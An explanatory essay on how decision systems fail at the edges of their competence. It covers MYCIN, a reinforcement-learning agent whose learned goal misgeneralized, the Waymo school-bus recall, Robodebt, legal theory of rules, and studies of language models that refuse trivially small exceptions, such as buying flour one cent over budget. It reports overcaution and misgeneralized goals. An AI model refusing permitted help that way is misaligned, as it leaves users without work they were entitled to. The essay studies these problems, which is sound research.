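# Recognising the limits of competence in learned decision-making systems

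## What competence means for a decision-making system

A decision-making system is a program or machine that takes in the facts of a case and returns a decision, such as a prescription, a label for an image, a turn of the steering wheel or a command to another computer. Any such system handles some cases well and others badly, and nothing in its construction guarantees a warning when it cannot handle a case. Research on the limits of competence covers which cases a system can handle, whether it can recognise those it cannot, and what should happen when one arises.

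An early example is MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes what happens when a user reports cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the course ended.

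The advice followed from the way MYCIN worked. Its medical knowledge consisted of production rules, each specifying an action to carry out when the recorded facts matched a pattern. The rules could refer to bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not to illness or death, because the program had no such categories. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy added that MYCIN did not predict what a treatment would do to the patient. He also knew of no formalism that could conveniently express two simultaneous processes, such as an antibiotic killing the bacteria while the damaged intestines lose fluid. The rules therefore worked exactly as written, but the outcome defeated the purpose for which doctors had supplied them.

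Yet MYCIN did well at the task it was built for. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult meningitis cases and collected ten prescriptions for each: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for the five Stanford faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN did not score higher partly because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, and the other four rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

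In both the cholera case and the meningitis trial, competence means reliably meeting a stated standard on a stated task under stated conditions. The task in the trial was to choose drugs for meningitis before a laboratory had identified the organism, and the conditions included a full written summary of each case. Yu and colleagues used two standards. MYCIN tied with four other prescribers who never missed a treatable organism when the drugs only had to cover the one that turned out to be responsible, but it came first when the standard was the approval of outside experts.

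A claim about what a system can do has no definite meaning without all three parts. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) reach much the same view from philosophy. They argue that assessing such a claim requires specifying test cases, a condition for success and the background conditions. In their example, someone claims to be able to spot forged Ming vases but is tested only on Yuan vases. Good results on Yuan vases are evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

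A system's competence boundary separates the cases where it meets its standard from those where it does not. Cholera was outside MYCIN's boundary because it was the wrong task. A change in conditions can also put a case outside the boundary, which is why makers of driverless cars specify an operational design domain, the roads and weather their vehicles can handle. These conditions can include the user. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as the physician had some and understood the program's limits. A physician would presumably know that cholera patients need treatment for their diarrhoea, and would look elsewhere for how to give it. The experts he consulted disagreed about whether that was enough to justify selling the program to doctors.

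### Brittleness and the attempt to write down common sense

McCarthy called programs like MYCIN "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually did not recognise their own limitations. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) adopted the word in *CYC* to describe how software fails on problems its builders did not foresee. Their example is a rule for a medical interview: if the doctor asks whether the patient has a condition and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule is not exactly wrong, but patients lie about some things. After a few mistaken diagnoses, somebody adds an "unless" clause listing what patients lie about, and then has to keep the list up to date.

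Lenat and colleagues blamed an illusion held by the rule's author. The rule seems sensible to people because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. For the program, the interview is an operation that returns "yes", "no" or "unknown", and the rule would run the same way if meaningless codes replaced every word in it.

Their proposed solution was CYC, a store of everyday knowledge that they planned to build by hand over about a decade. Given general facts about communication and memory, the program could work out the exceptions for itself, such as that the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to answer truthfully, or misremembered. They conceded that no list of exceptions is ever complete, because each further level of detail yields more of them, though they become less and less likely. A bigger store of facts therefore usefully extends the system's competence,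 but does not identify its new limits.

### Learned policies and distribution shift

Most of the systems in current debates instead use a learned policy, which is a mathematical function that maps inputs to outputs or actions and contains many adjustable numbers. A training procedure runs the function on examples, called the training data, or lets it act in an environment that gives rewards, and adjusts the numbers until the results improve. Nobody writes down when a given action is appropriate, so there is no record to consult afterwards.

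Without written conditions, a system also loses a way of marking the limits of its competence. When a user typed the name of a bacterium that MYCIN had no entry for, the program printed "unrecognized response". This marker was crude, and it missed cholera. The function at the core of a language model, as Harding and Sharadin describe it, takes a list of word fragments and returns a score for every fragment that might come next. It does so whatever the subject of the text, and it has no equivalent of a rule that fails to match.

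The training data stands in for the written conditions. If a system does well on new cases from the same source as that data, this is good evidence about further cases from that source and weaker evidence about any others. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is one that comes from a different source than the training data.

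A learned system can fail after a very small change from its training conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward in training as reaching the coin, so the agent had no data that distinguished the two goals. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. This change is easy to make, but only if developers anticipate the problem before training.

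### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A system that cannot consult the boundary of its own competence might still give some sign of doubt. Confidence is the probability a system assigns to its own output being right or its own attempt succeeding. It can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the frequency of success. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the outputs it gives 80% confidence are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance,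 and 1 is perfect.

To see how much the two can differ, suppose that three systems each make ten predictions and each gets seven right.

| System | Confidence on the seven right | Confidence on the three wrong | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all | 70% on all | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 100% on five, 40% on two | 40% on all | Yes | 0.86 |
| C | 100% on all | 99% on all | No | 1 |

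System A makes ten predictions, all with 70% confidence, and seven are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the three errors, because any cut-off accepts all ten predictions or none. System B is just as well calibrated, because all five of its 100% predictions are right and so are two of its five 40% predictions. Pairing each of B's seven right predictions with each of its three wrong ones makes 21 pairs. B gives the right prediction higher confidence in 15 pairs and equal confidence in 6, so it scores 18 out of 21, counting each tie as half. A user could act on B's five certain predictions and refer the other five to a person, which would avoid every error but make two unnecessary referrals.

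System C follows an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is very poor. A user who knew how its confidence scores were distributed could catch every mistake by setting a cut-off between 99% and 100%, but one who took the scores at face value would accept three wrong answers as almost certainly right.

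Servajean and Servajean also warn against comparing systems by AUROC alone. A system has mostly the same information for judging its answer as it had for choosing it, so a system that is better at the task will tend to score higher on discrimination too. They recommend a measure from psychology, meta-d′, which is how good at the task an ideal observer would have to be to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the system's actual performance, d′, gives a ratio that equals 1 when the system uses all the available information in its confidence ratings. On three two-choice language tasks, GPT-5 and two other models all had ratios between 0.5 and 1.

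### Confidence, authority and good aims

Confidence is easy to mistake for competence because people who sound sure often know their subject. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 language models on 524 items and ranked them by accuracy and by metacognitive sensitivity. One ranking was largely the reverse of the other. The evidence comes from one set of tests and few models, but the direction is striking because Servajean and Servajean's argument implies that the more accurate models should have had an advantage in metacognitive sensitivity.

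Authority is what a system has permission to do, and its scope of autonomy is the set of actions it may take without asking. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil compare an AI agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but must still get approval first. They describe a data-engineering agent in use at the company that they rated highly capable but deliberately held to a lower level of autonomy because of risk, reversibility and the organisation's readiness. Conversely, Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that a less capable agent can work alone if its tasks are simple and well defined.

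Good aims are harder to separate from competence. Once the coins had moved, the CoinRun agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as skilfully as before, but it went to the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Whether the agent was competent depends on how one states the task, since it could still get through levels but did not reliably collect the coins. Harding and Sharadin say that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed were it to "try", whether or not it ever does. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats what a system tends to do as separate from what it can do, and as needing its own tests.

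When a real system fails, it can be difficult to tell whether it lacked competence or pursued the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, the part that recurs in the same direction, and variance, the part that changes from one run to the next. They interpret bias as a sign that a system is consistently pursuing the wrong goal, and variance as a sign of incoherence. Across several models from 2025, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. That suggests many failures on long tasks are closer to accidents than to the pursuit of a wrong goal. The interpretation of bias seems less secure, since a model that lacks a fact may give the same wrong answer 30 times without pursuing any goal.

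### Three kinds of failure

A system can decide badly even within its competence boundary, since a standard of 95% allows one mistake in twenty. It can also fail to detect that a case is beyond its competence, as MYCIN did with cholera. Or it can detect this but respond badly, either by going ahead anyway or by stopping when stopping does harm. If MYCIN had flagged cholera as outside its field but still printed the tetracycline advice, the patient would have been no better off.

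Better medical rules help with bad decisions, and a test for unfamiliar cases helps the system notice when a case is unfamiliar, but neither determines what the system does once it has registered a problem. Psychologists use the word monitoring for judging one's own performance and control for changing what one does as a result. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on language models and finds that useful information about likely failure is often present but often does not change behaviour. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) calls this pattern "monitoring without control".

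*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models act on the limits of their competence. It measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas and counted an area as weak for a model if its accuracy there fell below its own median. The models then received tasks that combined areas, in which they could answer, decline or pass the work to a tool. On the weak parts, they chose to answer and were wrong 60% of the time. An outside program that enforced limits based on the scores cut this to 14%, partly because work that the program diverted could no longer count as a failure. Showing the models their own scores did not significantly reduce the failure rate, so ignorance of their weak areas could not be the whole explanation.

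Models do have some control, however. When Servajean and Servajean stated in the prompt that one of two answers carried a high risk, all three of their models shifted towards the safer one. Perhaps leaning towards caution within a single judgement is easier than leaving a task undone.

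## How a correctly followed rule can produce an absurd decision

MYCIN's advice on cholera would probably have killed the patient, even though the program had applied its rules correctly. Any system that decides by rule can fail in this way. For decades, legal philosophers have studied why this happens, because judges and police officers also apply general rules to cases the rule-makers never imagined.

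A rule selects cases by features that somebody can check, and these don't always match the outcome the rule is meant to achieve. For example, a minimum driving age is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, but the feature checked is whether an applicant has turned sixteen. Age and responsibility usually go together, but some fifteen-year-olds are careful and some forty-year-olds are reckless. A system that checks only age follows the rule correctly when it turns away the careful teenager and licenses the reckless adult.

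To find the mistake, an auditor has to know what the rule was for and what happened after it was applied, because repeating the steps gives the same answer. A system that stores only the rule has no record of its purpose or its outcomes.

The legal philosopher Schauer uses the driving age as an example in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). He calls a rule over-inclusive where it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive where it misses cases that its purpose gives reason to cover. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is over-inclusive for a well-behaved guide dog and under-inclusive for a bear or a pig.

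Better drafting can reduce the misfit between a rule and its purpose, but Schauer thinks some of it comes with having rules at all. On his account, a rule exists only when a generalisation is "entrenched", meaning that people treat it as a reason to act even in cases it fits badly. Someone who drops the generalisation whenever it misfits is using a rule of thumb and deciding by the purpose. A program that only checks features is an extreme case of entrenchment. A waiter can notice the guide dog's harness and question the rule, but the program has no way to consider the rule's purpose.

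### Vague words and clear words

The most famous example in this literature is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used it to argue that rules have a core of clear cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are. Hart later called this feature open texture, meaning that however carefully people word a rule, in some future case it will be unclear whether it applies.

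Hart gave two reasons why a rule cannot settle every case in advance, and Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, extends them from judges to AI models. Rule-makers cannot know all future facts, and their aims are unsettled for situations they have not considered. A council that has never seen an electric scooter has not decided how much quiet it would give up to let people ride one in the park. Hart thought that judges have to use discretion in such unclear cases, which he called the penumbra. Each decision then becomes a precedent, and Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, explains that these precedents gradually clarify what the rule means in unclear cases.

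Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core of a rule's meaning depends on the rule's purpose. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck seems clearly to be a vehicle, yet it is hardly obvious that a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks that Fuller had found a real conflict, but that the word "vehicle", which came from Hart's example, was an awkward choice for illustrating it. A truck bolted to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, and in that case the rule and good sense agree. Fuller's other example avoids this problem. A station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. Sleep is a physiological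 state, so the passenger has broken the rule. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf gave an older example, in which a surgeon performs an emergency operation in a street where the law forbids drawing blood.

Schauer also argues that Fuller damaged his own case by tying the meaning of words so closely to the context of their use. The truck is a striking counterexample only because everyone already knows that trucks are vehicles. Nobody would be puzzled if the patriots wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, because poppies are not vehicles.

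A system's confidence that a rule applies is not evidence that applying it makes sense, so a confidence score can help identify a vague word but not a clear word that produces a bad result. An image classifier enforcing the rule against vehicles in the park might assign a 55% probability to a roller skate being a vehicle, and that doubt would be a useful warning. It might assign 99% to the memorial truck, and it would be right. Using a confidence cut-off, the system would refer the roller skate to a person but turn the memorial away automatically.

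When the clear words of a statute lead to a bad outcome, courts have sometimes departed from them and sometimes enforced them. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had killed, although the statute on wills plainly entitled him to. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "before December 31" against people who had filed on December 31, although the wording was an obvious drafting mistake. The judges in both cases could recognise the conflict between the wording and the outcome, which a program that compares two dates cannot do.

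### The qualification problem

McCarthy approached the same difficulty from programming. *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984), the final part of his lecture on MYCIN, contrasts everyday reasoning with mathematical logic. Adding a fact often removes a conclusion in everyday reasoning, but never does in standard logic. For example, you may decide to ask someone with a car for a lift, drop the idea when you learn that the car is being repaired, and return to it when you learn that the car will be ready in half an hour.

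A written rule about giving someone a lift by car would need conditions about repairs, fuel, flat tyres and cars lent to relatives, and nobody could finish the list. The conditions for a rule to apply cannot all be stated in advance, which McCarthy called the qualification problem.

John McCarthy still considered logic useful. He had developed a method called circumscription, which lets a program assume that a property holds for as few things as the stated facts allow. A programmer can state that birds fly, add penguins and ostriches as exceptions, and later add exceptions to those exceptions, without rewriting the earlier entries. But someone still has to think of each exception, and until they do, the program treats the unforeseen case as a normal one.

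People can work with incomplete rules partly because they share an understanding of what others leave unsaid. McCarthy imagines a customer who orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. A judge would let the customer refuse to pay, even if nobody had mentioned a top. If the cage has a top and the customer objects that the bird is a penguin and doesn't need one, the judge would side with the builder, because the customer should have mentioned that the bird could not fly. Instructions to a program leave out just as much, but the program can fill the gaps only if someone has supplied the background knowledge or trained the program on it.

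### Waymo's school-bus recall

In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them while children could still have been crossing. US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side, is extended. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

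Waymo had already designed its driving software to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, when it released a new version on 20 August 2025. This version changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. With this change, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as possibly impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. It then applied the rule and moved the car on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its arm.

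The first known case was on 22 September, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then proceeded too early. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall on 10 December. The updated software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

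When NHTSA opened an investigation that October, it said the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Twelve citations in about seven weeks is therefore roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Police do not catch every violation, so the true rate was presumably higher, but a fault this rare is easy to miss in testing.

The feature was meant to let buses continue their journeys. A school bus with its arm out has stopped so that children can get on or off, and a car that drives past does not help it continue. It is less certain here than with the sleeping passenger that every step went right. The software may have wrongly predicted that the bus was about to move and applied a reasonable rule to a false premise, or the car may really have been in the way, in which case the mistake lay in how Waymo had ranked two duties. Waymo's explanation is compatible with both, and the company did not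 specify whether the predictor was learned. The remedy corrects the ranking, which should also make a wrong prediction harmless in this situation. A human driver could misjudge the bus in the same way and still stay put, because people stop for school buses regardless of what they expect the bus to do next.

### Robodebt

Waymo's two rules were each reasonable, but they clashed in a situation its designers had not foreseen. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid social security, faithfully followed a bad rule. Sheehy and Ng (2024), in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, report that it produced incorrect or inflated debts for over 450,000 people. Some lost their housing or went without food, and some died by suicide.

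A person's entitlement to benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Robodebt took their pay for the year from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. This works for someone with steady pay but fails for someone who works for part of the year and claims benefits for the rest.

In an invented example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000 in total, then loses the job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging the income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. At that income the benefit would be A$100, so the program calculates an overpayment of A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 altogether.

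Now suppose that someone else earns the same A$26,000 over the same months, but claims the full benefit while working and hides the wages.

| | Claimed after losing the job | Claimed while working and hid the wages |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Correct entitlement | A$6,500 | A$0 |
| True debt | A$0 | A$6,500 |
| Debt found by averaging | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

Averaging assigns both people the same debt because it ignores when they earned the money, which is the only difference between them. It charges the honest claimant A$5,200 too much and the dishonest one A$1,300 too little, so it is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

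The arithmetic was correct, but the averaging was unlawful. The law tied entitlement to actual income in each fortnight, and the government conceded in a Federal Court case in 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. A better detector of unusual cases would have helped little, because the rule failed for people with irregular work, which is common among those who claim benefits. Someone needed to compare the rule with the law before the scheme ran. The people affected were badly placed to make that comparison because, as Sheehy and Ng point out, they did not know that a program had calculated their debts and assumed that a human had checked them.

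### Adding exceptions

When a rule doesn't fit a case, the natural fix is to add an exception. A restaurant that bans dogs can admit guide dogs, and that may be enough. But in a larger set of rules, exceptions start to interact with each other.

Waymo's feature was already a kind of exception, since a yielding car stays put unless it is impeding a priority vehicle. The repair added a condition that the car should still stay put if it is facing a school bus with its signals on. If a bus breaks down with its lights stuck on and a police officer waves traffic past, the car needs another exception. Caputo makes the same point about the park, where an ambulance on its way to a heart attack victim needs an exception, and each new exception may bring its own exceptions.

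The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of exceptions. Ten exceptions form 45 pairs, and because each exception may or may not apply in a given case, there are 1,024 combinations. Twenty exceptions form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Most of these will never arise or will do no harm, but designers cannot test them all to find the harmful ones.

The school-bus repair has a mixed record so far. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It did so because most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety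 Violations* (2026). Waymo and NHTSA could both be right, since a fleet that does better than human drivers can still break the law regularly. The later incidents do not prove that the new condition clashed with another, because NHTSA has yet to determine their causes. Other situations have needed repairs too, and by the end of that month Waymo had recalled its 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

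### Replacing the rule with a learned objective

If a rule produces absurd decisions because of its wording, developers could instead train a system to bring about the outcome the rule was meant to achieve. A learned system can respond to details that nobody thought to list, such as the harness on a guide dog. It may do this well when its training cases resemble the cases it handles in use.

But training needs a measurable target, and developers can usually measure only a proxy, a quantity that tends to go with the purpose but isn't identical to it. Suppose an agency replaced Robodebt's averaging with a model trained on old cases to predict who had been overpaid. The agency's files would show which debts officials had raised, which are not always the debts people owed, so the model would learn to repeat the officials' mistakes. Even an accurate target is not enough if something else coincides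 with it throughout training. This is how the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

Schauer describes a similar regress in law. Just as a rule can fail to serve its purpose in a particular case, that purpose can fail to serve a deeper one. For example, someone might protect free speech to support public deliberation, and value deliberation because it supports democracy, but then meet a case in which restricting deliberation would serve democracy better. Replacing a rule with its immediate purpose can therefore still produce decisions that conflict with the deeper purpose.

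A learned objective is also harder to inspect than a coded rule. Anyone with payslips and a calculator could show what was wrong with Robodebt's averaging. Sheehy and Ng contrast coded rules, which give a predetermined output for each type of input, with systems that infer patterns from past data, some of which people cannot interpret. If an agency cannot explain a decision, the person affected has trouble challenging it. Giving a language model the rule in plain English does not solve this because, as Caputo notes, how the model interprets the words is also opaque.

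### Discretion and the case for rigid rules

The third remedy is to let someone set the rule aside when it doesn't fit the situation. This can turn a good decision into a bad one, as an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that a Waymo car was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop for a bus that had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

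The assistant was asked a question of fact and did not have full power to waive a rule. Still, the car had already made the right decision, and the human assistant reversed it. A rigid rule to wait until the arm retracted would have led to a better outcome.

Schauer defends rigid rules because officials who may depart from a rule whenever it looks unjust or silly will sometimes misjudge what is unjust or silly. He asks whether it could be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases to one that makes ten, even though the six mistakes may be easy to spot individually.

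It is easy to see how discretion could produce the higher figure. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 6 cases out of 1,000. An official with the power to override it corrects 4 of those, but also overrides it wrongly in 8 of the 994 cases where it was right. That leaves 2 old mistakes and adds 8 new ones. More generally, let *m* be the share of cases that the rule gets wrong, *h* the share of those that the official corrects, and *f* the share of the remaining cases that the official wrongly overrides. If every mistake costs the same, discretion helps only when

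*h* × *m* > *f* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 0.6% and *h* at two-thirds, *f* has to stay below about 0.4%. Even an official who caught every misfit would have to keep it below about 0.6%. The better the rule, the fewer false alarms it takes for departures from it to add more mistakes than they prevent. In practice, some mistakes do more harm than others, and Schauer counts their harm as well as their number. If a rule's rare failures kill people, preventing them may be worth many small errors.

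Schauer also argues that the designer of a decision system and an official who decides within it can reasonably disagree. An official who has weighed everything and concluded that the rule is wrong today may be rational to break it. The designer may be just as rational to stop them, knowing that officials often reach that conclusion by mistake. The designer has to rely on rewards and penalties to control people, and Schauer thinks societies find it hard to punish someone whose disobedience turned out well. A designer can often block software, however, from taking the action at all.

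A separate defence of following rules concerns authority. Congress might improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, but that would not give Congress the right to do so alone. Schauer develops this view of rules as a way of dividing power among decision-makers in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). It implies that even an AI agent that judged exceptions better than its operator would need permission to make them.

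Schauer thinks that whether rigid rules are best depends on who is deciding and in what setting. By that reasoning, a machine with poor judgement should have little freedom to depart from its rules, just like an official with poor judgement. The case for restraint is stronger for machines because one mistake can be copied across many of them. An officer with bad judgement affects one beat, whereas Waymo's faulty release put the same mistake into 3,067 cars.

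Schauer suggests that a society may need judges with the power to revise rules when the results are too unjust or silly to tolerate. A program running Robodebt's averaging has no such power, which weakens the comparison with a judge. It will keep issuing wrong debts, even after 400,000 of them, unless someone outside it has both the information and the authority to stop it.

A compromise may be possible, similar to the one Schauer finds in American courts. Judges there generally follow a rule unless a very strong reason against it turns up, and he tentatively suggests that they look only briefly for such a reason, without reopening the whole question each time. A machine could likewise apply its rule, check briefly for signs that the result defeats the rule's purpose, and pass any flagged case to a person instead of making its own exception. The check's value would depend on how often it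 caught results that did defeat the purpose and how often it raised false alarms. Researchers have begun to measure this by testing language models on cases where a rule should have an exception.

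## How language models handle exceptions to rules

Language models can stick to a rule when most people would make an exception, even though, unlike programs that only check features, they have learned from a great deal of writing about why people make rules. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) tested this with ten everyday scenarios in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour in the shop costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this case, 92.3% would buy the flour, but the models mostly refused.

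Each scenario stated a policy and then described a request that broke it by one of six amounts. The flour, for example, could cost as much as $25. Other scenarios involved a loan applicant with a low credit score, an essay handed in after the deadline and a pizza customer outside the delivery area. In December 2024, the researchers put all ten to 303 people in the United States, choosing the size of each violation at random, so about 50 people judged each case. They also tested 13 models:

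- **OpenAI:** o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5
- **Google DeepMind:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite
- **Meta:** Llama 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout

People and models alike had to answer yes or no.

People considered the size of the violation. 90.6% refused the order when the customer lived 15 miles beyond the delivery limit, but 59.6% accepted it when the customer lived a hundredth of a mile beyond it. On an empty road, 83.3% would run a red light to help someone who had fainted. If a family's income was one dollar over the limit for immediate food stamps, 79.1% would still provide them. The models' refusal rates usually stayed close to 100%, however small the violation.

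In another scenario, a shop takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return one that arrived torn. Here 72.7% of people would accept the return, while o1 refused because the shirt was not in its original condition. The disagreement is partly about a vague phrase, since "original condition" could mean the shirt's condition when the customer received it. In the flour case, the price is clearly over the limit, and the only question is whether to buy anyway.

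Google's models were the most flexible and OpenAI's the least. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and violation, than Anthropic's in 58, than Meta's in 55 and than Google's in 48. These counts somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because OpenAI's models gave about 2,000 answers per combination and Anthropic's only 30, and small differences are harder to detect in small samples.

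### Prompts, reasoning and fine-tuning

DiSorbo and colleagues then tried to make the models more flexible. Telling a model to decide by consequences, by duty or by virtue changed the reasons it gave much more than its answers. GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent on flour whether it was told to decide by consequences or by virtue. In the first case, its reason was that the friend might be upset, and in the second, that buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity.

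Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between the model's refusal rate and people's, averaged across cases, fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which were trained to reason before answering, were also rigid.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, worked much better. The examples were the human participants' yes-or-no answers, with or without their explanations.

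| Average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuned on yes or no | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuned on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, but this holds only for GPT-4o. Gemini did slightly better without them on the scenarios it was trained on. The GPT-4o results also cover fewer scenarios, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training files, possibly for breaking its usage policies.

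The improvement on unfamiliar scenarios is more impressive, because the models learned to be more lenient about small violations than large ones. They could have closed much of the gap with people by saying yes more often, so the researchers shuffled the six sizes of violation and compared the models with people again. The models matched people better with the sizes in their real order than in the shuffled ones.

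The size of the gap is harder to interpret. In the torn-shirt case, 27.3% of people refused, so a model that always sided with the majority would still differ from the human refusal rate by about 27 points. A model scores best on this measure by reproducing the mix of human opinions, which may not be what a shop wants when it handles returns.

A carefully written prompt may achieve some of the same effect. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, prompted GPT-4o to separate the user's goal from the stated rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. This raised its score from 16 to 19 out of 20 scenarios, while a plain request to think step by step lowered it to 15. The evidence is weak because the test was small and Khan decided which answers counted as correct. In the one scenario marked wrong under the new prompt,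 GPT-4o refused to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance, and Khan defended the refusal.

### Judging a violation and granting an exception

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) provides good evidence against one explanation for the rigidity, that models do not understand what rules are for. The study used short stories in which a rule's wording and its purpose could conflict. In one, much like Schauer's restaurant example, a guide dog violates only the wording of a ban on dogs, while a misbehaving monkey violates only the ban's stated purpose of keeping unruly pets from disturbing customers. People and models rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the visitor had broken the rule.

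Wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings, as they did people's. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers wrote new stories after the first four models' training cutoffs, and both still affected the ratings. Unexpectedly, the new stories made people rely slightly less on wording, and the models shifted in the same direction. In a second experiment with newer models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, the typical correlation between a model's ratings and people's average ratings was about 0.91.

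The latest experiment tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and two other models, and varied how much they reasoned before answering. Both factors mattered at every level of reasoning. More reasoning made little difference for most models, but it led Claude Sonnet 5 to put less weight on wording.

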